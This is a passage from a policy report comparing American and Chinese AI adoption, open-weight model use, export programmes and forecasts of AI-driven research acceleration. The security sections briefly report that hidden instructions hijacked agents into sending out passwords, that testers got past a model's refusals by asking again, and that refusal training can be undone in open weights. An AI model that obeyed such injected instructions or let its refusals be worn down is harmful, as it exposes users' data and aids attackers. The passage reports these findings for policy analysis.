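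American use may be shallow too. The share of American workers using generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, and the share of adults using it outside work rose from 36% to 50%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). These figures don't show how much each person used it. The evidence suggests that regular use is more common in the United States than in China, but it isn't strong enough to show how large the difference is.

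### Factories and robots

China's strongest claim to lead is in manufacturing. Its factories have installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year since 2021, according to the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. This fits badly with Ding's older evidence that Chinese firms were slow to buy robots. China installs so many partly because it has the world's largest manufacturing sector, but a country that was bad at spreading technology would not be buying machines on this scale.

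However, a robot isn't necessarily an AI system. Most industrial robots repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint, and don't need language models. Zhu (2026), in *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, finds that AI in Chinese manufacturing is moving into core production but is still at an early stage. The main obstacles are data and engineering. A model needs records of a machine's past failures to predict the next one, and someone has to connect the model to the machine.

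The Chinese government is also trying to speed up the spread of AI through humanoid robots. The carmaking city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker, to bring it into local car supply chains. Harvard D3 presents this as an example of diffusion and also cites UBTECH's 4,091 patent filings, but by Ding's definitions patents measure innovation. Showing diffusion would require knowing how many UBTECH robots are doing useful work and whether the car factories would have bought them without the city's money.

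*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that early deployment could eventually give China better technology as well. Factories that use AI produce data about real machines and materials, which developers use to improve their models, and the better models encourage more factories to adopt them. American chip controls do little to interrupt this cycle, because a factory can run a small, specialised model on modest hardware. The argument is plausible for robots, which can't learn to handle objects from text on the internet. But the cycle requires factories to collect usable data and share it with developers, and Zhu's findings suggest that a lack of such data is still holding adoption back.

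China clearly has more robots than the United States. There is too little evidence to say which country's factories use AI more, because the Chinese evidence is mostly examples and the best American surveys combine factories with other kinds of business.

### Whether AI has raised productivity

Productivity matters most to Ding's theory, and so far there is little sign that AI has had a large effect on it in either country. The best survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

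Limited use may explain this. In the same survey, more than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, even an executive who got twice as much done in that time would produce less than 4% more. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or roughly half a percent a year. That would be a useful gain for a whole economy, though much less than AI enthusiasts predict.

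In a Federal Reserve survey of small American businesses, nearly half used AI, and 71% of those reported higher productivity, according to PrincetonInfo's *Census Bureau*. This means about a third of all the firms surveyed reported a gain. In the four-country survey, at most about one in seven AI-using firms could have seen a productivity effect, even if every firm that saw one used AI. Both surveys rely on people's impressions, and the wording of the questions may account for much of the difference. An owner who saves an hour a day on paperwork may well say that AI has made the business more productive, while an executive asked about the whole firm may see no change in its output.

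Judging by employment, AI does not seem to have changed American firms much yet. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Firms may still have become more productive by producing more with the same staff, but the result is evidence against a general reorganisation of work by early 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, and surveys that look back several years will take time to reflect that.

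There is no comparable evidence for China. Citi's survey found efficiency gains among chatbot users, especially heavy users who trusted AI with reasoning and creative work. But people who find a tool useful are more likely to use it heavily, so the survey doesn't show that heavier use would help everyone else. ThePrint's *China’s AI Push has scale. But substance?* argues that the user count doesn't reveal whether AI is changing the economy or people are just enjoying chatbots, and that data on this are opaque. National productivity statistics don't help much either. Ding cites estimates that China's productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it. These estimates show why Beijing wants a new source of growth, but they end before generative AI appeared.

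### China's AI Plus plan

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, made widespread adoption the centre of its AI policy with a plan called "AI Plus". The plan covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It wants China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035.

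It's unclear what would count towards these percentages. A phone with a built-in AI assistant could count as an adopted smart device even if its owner never opens the assistant, so China could meet the 2027 target through ordinary phone sales, with little change in how firms work. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan points out that the plan is broad, covering medical diagnosis and scientific models as well as AI for philosophy research and for "spiritual comfort and companionship". He finds its suggestions on data, computing power and training fairly vague and largely repeated from existing policy.

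In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke pointed out that the AI+ plan never mentions artificial general intelligence or chips. He took this to mean that the plan was about getting value from AI in production and daily life, not that Beijing considered either unimportant.

Local governments carry out much of China's effort to spread AI. Harvard D3 reports that central targets quickly become local mandates, as when Liuzhou invested in UBTECH. Beijing also subsidises access to models, partly because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. Cheap access should help small firms experiment, but mandates are riskier because they give local officials a reason to overstate adoption.

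The growth in users is weak evidence that AI Plus is working. CNNIC counted 249 million users in December 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million in December 2025. Three-quarters of the year's increase came before the State Council published the plan, and growth slowed afterwards. DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 is a more likely cause of the boom. Adoption by firms would be a better test, since firms are the plan's main route to higher productivity, but it is also the area with the least Chinese data.

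Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that putting AI into every part of society could produce enormous growth but also accelerate social unrest. Citi found that Chinese users were already anxious about their jobs, though it regarded labour market disruption as still largely theoretical.

### American adoption and training policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also treats slow adoption as a major problem. It proposes places where companies can test AI under lighter regulation, and government-led work on standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and farming. It would also direct existing education and training funds towards AI skills and let employers pay for workers' AI training tax-free. The plan has no national adoption target like China's and leaves most decisions to firms.

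Ding thinks much more than this is needed. In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025), he sets out a national strategy for what he calls a "diffusion marathon". He told Wang that community colleges and skill certificates should offer more ways into AI engineering. He concedes that the Action Plan includes some of the right elements, but in the South China Morning Post interview he compared them to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out".

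Adoption by American firms has risen steadily since the plan came out, but it was already rising before. The Census Bureau changed its survey question four months after publication, so nobody can use its figures to check whether growth sped up. Training programmes would take longer still to show results. American firms may be adopting AI at this pace largely because the models have become more useful, which would have happened without the plan.

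## The spread of Chinese open models abroad

Chinese AI reaches foreign companies mainly through open-weight models. If Ding is right that power comes from using a technology widely, an American firm that becomes more productive with a Chinese model adds to American power. Foreign use would help China only if it brought something in return, such as revenue, data or influence.

### From download to product

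Suppose a Brazilian retailer wants software that sorts customer complaints. An engineer downloads a small Qwen model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. She trains it further on a few thousand old complaints, which produces a derived model. The retailer can run this model on its own computers or pay a hosting company to do so. The engineer then builds it into the help desk, and customers never find out which company's model is sorting their complaints.

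Outsiders can see the first step fairly well and the last one hardly at all.

| Step | What outsiders can count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Downloads from Hugging Face | Whether anyone uses the copy, and how much |
| Adaptation | Derived models that people upload | Derived models that companies keep private |
| Hosting | Tokens sent through routing services | Traffic that goes straight to a host or developer |
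| Use in a product | Companies' own announcements | Nearly everything else |

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, according to figures Luong takes from the ATOM project, which promotes American open models. In the month to 8 December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese. By March 2026, Hugging Face held over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, more than from any Western model family.

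The most downloaded model that month was a small one from ByteDance that writes video captions, adapted from an older Qwen model. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of demand for the best Chinese models. Automated systems can also inflate the counts by downloading a new copy every time they start. The count of derived models includes compressed copies and mergers of existing models, so 100,000 derived models don't necessarily have 100,000 different uses.

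### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Routing services, which let a developer reach many companies' models through one connection, provide more recent data by publishing how many tokens each model handles. The two with the best figures are OpenRouter and the AI Gateway run by Vercel, an American web-hosting company.

| Service | Period in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
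|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | April | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | August | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter | Late November | 78% | Just over 25% |

The first two rows come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), which counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight developers, so they are in effect figures for Chinese models. The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). By October, the open-weight share of tokens on Vercel had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

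The open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter was 31% in early December 2025 and more than doubled over the following year, according to the platform's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Seven Chinese developers accounted for 87% of open-weight tokens in the last eight weeks of the study, 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports. Together, these shares imply that Chinese models handled about two-thirds of all tokens on the platform in late November. In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, so the Chinese share was at least 53%. The three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), which is also the source for the other counts that week.

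These shares overstate how many people use Chinese models. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so it uses far more tokens than a person typing questions. In October the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average request from a person. One programmer with a busy agent can use more tokens than hundreds of people with chatbots. Routing services also attract customers who want to compare prices, and their data exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT directly or buys model access from a developer or a big cloud company.

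American models are far ahead in website traffic, however, with 93% of worldwide visits to the leading chatbot sites in August 2025, according to a RAND estimate that Luong cites. In December 2025, ChatGPT's site had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek's had 451 million.

### Use by American companies

Chinese models received 4.5% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. Their share stayed above 30% every week from 8 February 2026 to early July, peaking at 46%, according to Quartz (2026). Later in the summer it was about 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, which cites Bloomberg. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbot, and the delivery company DoorDash has also adopted Chinese models.

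The share is much lower when measured by number of companies. The payments company Ramp found that 6.1% of its customers that buy AI paid for a platform serving open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026). This figure leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, but it still suggests that a fairly small group of heavy users sends most of the tokens. It also casts doubt on a popular estimate, by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That estimate was a rough guess, and start-ups aren't typical companies.

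### What the cheaper model saves

The saving from a low price per token depends on the job. GPT-5.5 costs $5.00 per million input tokens and DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14, according to Park, writing for the news site Forkast. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests to finish a programming job, each with 85,000 input tokens, about the average on OpenRouter. Those 8.5 million tokens would cost $42.50 with GPT-5.5 and $1.19 with V4 Flash.

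Hosts charge less for text that the model has recently processed, about an eighth of the normal price on OpenRouter. If nine-tenths of the input qualifies for that discount, the job costs $9.03 with GPT-5.5 and $0.25 with V4 Flash. Output adds only a little to both costs because it makes up about 1% of an agent's tokens.

Whether to save the $8.78 depends on how much more often the cheaper model fails and what a failure costs:

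break-even cost of a failure = difference in price ÷ difference in success rate

If GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time and the cheaper model 97%, the break-even cost of fixing a failure is $439. A company that can fix one for less saves money with the cheaper model. On CAISI's test of rewriting programs, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro by 34 percentage points. With a difference that large, the break-even cost falls to about $26, which is less than an hour of a programmer's time. So a model some months behind is the better purchase for routine work, or where software can check the result and try again. It is a poor choice for hard jobs where failures are expensive or difficult to notice.

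The 36-fold price comparison is rather unfair, because GPT-5.5 was a flagship and V4 Flash is a small model. On Vercel, V4 Flash costs a sixteenth of the average price per token, while GPT-5-Nano, one of OpenAI's small models, costs a sixth, or about 2.7 times as much as V4 Flash. Among stronger models, Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 in January 2026, when both had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. In September the best open models were 2 or 3 points behind closed ones on that index at 30% to 60% of the price, according to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, but its figures are in line with the others.

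A model with a low price per token can still cost more to use if it needs more tokens or more attempts. When NIST tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, one American model reached similar performance for 35% less on average.

Customers seem to choose roughly in line with this arithmetic. Vercel found that they first decide how good a model the task needs, then look for a low price among models of that standard. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the programming tokens on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Chinese models have since begun to compete for better-paid work. In November, OpenRouter customers spent more on writing software than on any other task. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

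### The "Two Loops" argument

In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong argues that adoption helps Chinese developers catch up. In the first loop, a company releases a model's weights, and developers around the world adapt the model. Chinese companies build on these adaptations and on one another's models, and the improved models attract more users. In the second loop, Chinese factories use AI, generating industrial data that developers can use to improve it.

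Engineers can adapt a small open model to a factory's needs in days. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of an AI agent's routine work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large ones. If they are right, much of AI's economic value may come from models that need few advanced chips.

The evidence for the first half of the first loop is good, since developers clearly do download and adapt Chinese models. The evidence that this makes the next Chinese model better is much weaker. Two of Luong's examples, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen and ByteDance's captioning program, show Chinese companies learning from each other, which they could have done without foreign users. Luong also points out that popular open models help new companies attract staff and investors, which is a more plausible benefit of fame abroad. MiniMax raised $619 million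 when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, although investors had other reasons to buy.

A strong loop should also have shortened the lag. American companies' use of Chinese models grew at least sixfold between early 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's scores show little change in the lag over that time. This suggests that any effect has been modest so far, but it doesn't refute Luong, because the shortage of chips might have lengthened the lag without the loop. American developers can also study the public improvements, and they have better chips to train with.

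### What comes back to China

Who runs a Chinese open model largely determines who earns money from it and who sees users' requests. If a customer pays DeepSeek for access, DeepSeek gets the money and sees the requests. It usually gets neither if the customer runs the model on its own computers or rents it from an American host. Many American start-ups choose American hosts to keep users' data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

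Revenue has been small compared with use. DeepSeek's models accounted for 46% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter over the year but 31% of open-weight spending. At the current split between open and closed models, that would be about 8% of all spending on the platform, and part of that goes to other companies that host the models. Moonshot and Z.ai have done better by charging more. On Vercel in July, their latest models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's but still won customers. Moonshot's share of spending there quadrupled in a month, though only to 2.3%.

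Luong worries that Chinese models could become the standard starting point for developers everywhere, which would let Chinese companies shape data formats and the design of later systems. This seems unlikely among customers who rent models through a gateway. On Vercel, they can switch models by changing one line of code, and they often do. Google's share of tokens there fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November most of the traffic ran on models less than two months old. Chinese companies displace one another just as quickly. Gul reports that Xiaomi's models handled nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens within a year of their launch, but by late November models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent held the top four places.

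Companies that have adapted a model are more committed to it, because they would have to repeat the training and testing if they switched. Luong's concern is more convincing in their case. Still, Beijing can't threaten to cut off a company that already has the weights. It could only stop Chinese developers from releasing new models.

The weights of a Chinese model can carry political influence, whoever hosts them. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. A company can train a model to answer differently, but a company that uses it only to sort complaints may never notice the problem. There is little evidence of how often such answers reach foreign users or change anyone's mind.

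### Security fears and bans

NIST also tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent, for example by making it send out a user's password. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those using leading American models. The test dates from September 2025 and the only Chinese models tested were DeepSeek's, so it is weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. A bank would still want to test any of these models itself before giving it access to customers' accounts.

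Several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, soon after it became famous. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia and Taiwan barred its products from government devices. These measures mostly concerned DeepSeek's own app and service, which send data to China. They didn't stop private companies from running its models on other servers.

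In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged copying. DW reported that Beijing called the threats "technological bullying". American hosts and large companies have lawyers and auditors, so a ban could force them to drop Chinese models, but it would be very hard to enforce against a programmer with a downloaded copy. A ban would also raise costs for American firms and so slow the adoption of AI in the United States, and Ding thinks adoption matters most.

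### Why Chinese companies release weights, and why some don't

Giving away a model makes sense for a company that is behind. Few foreign customers would pay an unfamiliar Chinese company for a slightly weaker closed model, and many wouldn't trust it with their data. Open weights avoid both problems. They also let foreign hosts run the model for users on the hosts' own chips, which helps a developer that has too few. Beijing encourages the practice. By Luong's count, the number of Chinese open models in Epoch AI's database rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. The United States still had more, with 622.

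Developers have less reason to release a model's weights as the model improves, because once customers will pay a high price for it, every other company that hosts it becomes a competitor. Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, and Digital Applied (2026) listed Xiaomi's and MiniMax's flagship models as closed too. MiniMax has since promised to follow Moonshot's practice of releasing weights a few weeks after launch. The delay gives the developer a short monopoly, which may cover most of the model's useful life if customers move on after two months.

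If more Chinese companies kept their best models closed, they would earn more from each foreign customer but probably have fewer customers. Some American companies have moved toward open models and others toward closed ones. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the nine most-used models on OpenRouter in November 2026. Meta, once the main American supplier of open models, was reportedly turning to closed ones by late 2025.

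### American efforts to export AI

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that will sell American AI abroad with government help. Each group had to offer everything from chips and data to models, security and applications, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments. Selected packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply with a single deal instead of a full package.

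By July, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications from companies for the US AI export program, three times as many as it expected, although officials warned that they had too few staff (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November, the department also announced an agreement to export tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

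Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A rich Gulf state would probably buy Nvidia chips without diplomatic help. Poorer countries, where free weights are most attractive, are harder to win as customers. Washington's policies also conflict. On the day it named the 33 groups, it added licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

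The programme only partly competes with Chinese open models, because it sells large systems to governments and big companies, while a developer can start using Qwen in an afternoon without signing a contract. Foreign data centres can also run Chinese models on American chips, so the United States could sell the hardware without getting people to use American models.

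## When being first could be decisive

A lead of a few months did not decide which country became the leading power in any of Ding's historical cases. People who think AI will be different mostly don't dispute that history, but they argue that AI can speed up its own improvement, spread much faster than electricity did, or give one country a military advantage before others can respond. If they are right about any of this, a six-month lead could matter far more in AI than it did in machine tools.

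### How a research lead could feed itself

AI companies already use their best models to help build the next ones, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The leading company gets this help before its competitors do, which could extend its lead. In the extreme form of this process, an "intelligence explosion", years of progress would happen in months or less.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, warns that such an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and copies of a good enough model could add the equivalent of millions more. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who see this research from the inside but also have reasons to think it momentous. The paper cites Anthropic's figure that AI systems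 completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

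A doubling of progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training and on how efficiently the developer's methods use it. Suppose that each normally contributes half of the progress and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, methods must then improve three times as fast. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so making them faster helps less than proportionally. If people and experiments matter equally, and the compute for experiments stays fixed:

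speed-up in finding better methods = √(speed-up of researchers)

Tripling the rate of discovery therefore requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra estimates four to nine times, depending on the assumptions, and raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the two figures are close, which is somewhat reassuring.

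### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its predictions within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's findings to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

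All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. Their methods give somewhat different dates. A superhuman AI researcher is one so good that a company would choose it, with no human researchers, over the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

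| Method | Projected date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, filtered to match today's 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

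The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods draw on data from one company. METR's central estimate is also very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. According to Lorica, the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, so the doubling may partly reflect a good year at Anthropic. In July, scaling01 similarly found that Anthropic's trend line was rising by 25 points a year on the ECI, while OpenAI's was rising by 14.3, slower than Z.ai's 16.2.

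Outsiders can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The forecasters' record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They first expected too much progress and then, in the summer of 2026, too little. Their dates for 2027 are worth taking seriously as a possibility, but they are a weak basis for a precise schedule.

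In September, the novelist and futurist Ramez Naam argued the opposite in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), estimating that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also argued that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings weaken that argument, but they don't settle whether the acceleration will continue. According to Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that depends on whether doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. If it does, the improved AI can more than make up for the next discoveries being harder. If efficiency less than doubles, each round of improvement gives a smaller push than the last, and the acceleration fades.

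### Whether the follower speeds up too

China's lag need not grow even if American AI progress accelerates. Suppose AI starts to speed up research once models reach a certain level, and Chinese models reach that level seven months after American ones. Chinese research would also speed up seven months later, so the lag would stay at seven months. The gap in ability would be wider during those months, though, because American models would be improving faster.

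The lag grows if Chinese developers can't get the same benefit. In early 2026, the US led by about 8 ECI points, and both countries were improving by about 14 points a year. If the American pace doubled and the Chinese pace didn't change, the gap would be about 22 points after a year.

| | At the start | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in ECI points | 8 | 22 |
| Backward-looking lag | 6.9 months | 9.4 months |
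| Forward-looking lag, at an unchanged Chinese pace | 6.9 months | 18.9 months |

The backward-looking lag grows by only two and a half months, while the time China would need to reach the new American level nearly triples. A self-reinforcing lead could therefore be well under way before the backward-looking lag, the usual measure, had grown much.

So far, being first hasn't stopped others from keeping up. After reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the American frontier improved more than twice as fast on the ECI as before, and Chinese developers matched the faster pace without falling more months behind. But others could see reasoning working in a public product, whereas the current acceleration comes from tools and experiments inside companies. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its competitors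 don't yet know everything that matters.

Chinese companies are trying to start the same loop. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. Their models have some of the necessary skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, scaling01 found. Moonshot also reported that K3 had written a compiler for such programs that matched or beat standard tools, and had designed a small chip in a 48-hour run. Clark points out in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot did not describe using any of this to train K3 itself.

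Compute is the more serious obstacle. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting those extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses this formula:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

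By this formula, a developer with equally productive researchers and a tenth of the research compute would progress at 35% of the leader's pace. It may be unable to make some discoveries at all. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A company that can run only small experiments might test such a method and discard it.

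Chinese developers have done much better than 35% of the American pace, presumably because they haven't had to discover everything for themselves. A shortage of compute would slow an intelligence explosion in both countries, but it would hurt China more, especially if American companies kept their newest methods secret. Theft could undo that advantage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model's weights too. But China would still need chips to run the stolen model. As scaling01 points out, the number of chips a country has determines how many copies it can run and how fast they work, which would matter a great deal in a war.

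Ding has answered the argument about self-improvement only briefly. In his December 2024 podcast interview with EIG, he called it a reasonable view but expected commercial use to be "a little messier than that", because people would still have to monitor the systems and organisations would have to adapt. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects instant economic growth, but it doesn't really address research inside an AI company, where the developer and the user are the same.

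### Whether AI can do the work of adopting itself

An office can start using a new model the day it comes out, over its existing internet connection, whereas a factory owner who wanted electric motors in 1900 had to buy machinery and rebuild. Current AI agents can also do part of the work that used to make adoption slow. An agent can read the documentation for an old billing system, write the software that connects it to a model, test the connection and draft instructions for the staff. If agents become good enough at this, a shortage of engineers will hold a country back much less than Ding's theory implies.

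Faster adoption would also make a short lead more valuable. Six months is just over 1% of the 40 years that electricity took to spread through American factories. If AI spread in five years, six months would be 10% of that period.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting those products adopted each have their own speed limit. A better model can appear overnight, but a hospital still has to test whether a product works on its patients, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change how its doctors and nurses work. These steps depend on people and institutions, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.

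Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Organisations have good reasons to move slowly where errors can kill, and regulators often require them to. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust counts of users. About 40% of American adults had tried generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

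Models have improved greatly since the essay was published, and the speed of adoption now varies widely between organisations. AI's share of research work at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in five months. But an AI company is about the easiest place to adopt AI. Its work is already on computers, its staff are experts, software can check many of the results, and it doesn't need a regulator's approval to try a new way of running experiments. American nursing homes, which use AI much less than doctors' offices do, have few of these advantages.

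Ordinary firms are somewhere in between. If the share of American employers using AI keeps rising as it did in the year to November 2026, it will reach half around the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's launch. That would be far quicker than electricity, but the bar for AI is lower. Electricity took 40 years to supply half of the power in factories, whereas the Census survey counts any firm that used a chatbot once in two weeks. Hours of use are still low, at 1.5 a week for the executives in the four-country survey.

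The evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account for most of the economy but contradicts it for AI research. It doesn't show what would happen if AI could do all white-collar work, which Lifland and colleagues think possible before 2028. New firms that used AI for nearly everything wouldn't have to retrain anyone and could take customers from slower competitors, but they would still need licences, customers' trust and, in many industries, buildings and machines. Such a model would also give the leading country an advantage only until others could download something nearly as good.

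### Time for defenders

In security, a small group can use a new ability without waiting for the rest of the economy. A few dozen people with a model that finds unknown software flaws could break into thousands of networks, or help protect them. AISI describes the months-long gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar.

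Once this period ends, it cannot be restored, because nobody can withdraw published weights or monitor every copy, and users can usually undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks in the institute's tests, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. V4 Pro is also cheaper for attackers to use than Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which it matched on separate tasks. On security tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

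Some defenders have much less time than the headline lag suggests. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to a limited group, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it on one test of writing attacks. Organisations with access from the start had all of that time, but those that had to wait for Fable 5, the public version, had just over two months. Fable's safeguards also block some of the work defenders need to do.

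Defenders also have to install the fixes. A software company might use AI to find and repair a flaw in a week, while hospitals and water companies take months to update their machines. A four-month lead does little for an organisation that takes six months to install an update. So the value of being first here also depends on how quickly security updates spread. Ding's emphasis on ordinary engineers applies well to the people who maintain a small town's computers.

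### Money and organisation in armed forces

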